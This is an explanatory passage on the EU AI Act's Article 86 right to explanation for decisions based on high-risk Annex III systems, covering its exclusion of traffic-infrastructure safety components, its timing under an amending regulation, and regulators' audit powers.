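Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, lets some people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful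 to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act is closest to giving reasons for one decision, and it doesn't require the organisation to publish the full policy. The systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those for recruitment and credit scoring. A firm that rejected applicants mainly because of a hidden correlational feature would find it hard to explain those decisions without revealing the feature.

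Drivers have no such right at a traffic light, because Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic. A controller designed only to reduce delay may not be a safety component, but in that case the right doesn't apply either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states that performance optimisation and service efficiency alone are not safety functions.

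Article 86's status in December 2026 is uncertain even for the systems it covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it takes effect, and the amending regulation leaves the article unchanged. However, the regulation postpones the main rules for Annex III systems, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date for the Annex III rules. An applicant who demands an explanation before that date may have a legal right to one but find it difficult to enforce.

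If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The amended Act also supports disclosure to auditors. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order operators to provide access and explanations, and it can appoint independent auditors. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities. These powers let officials examine a system without making its policy public, but they don't require anyone to test the system with users who act strategically.
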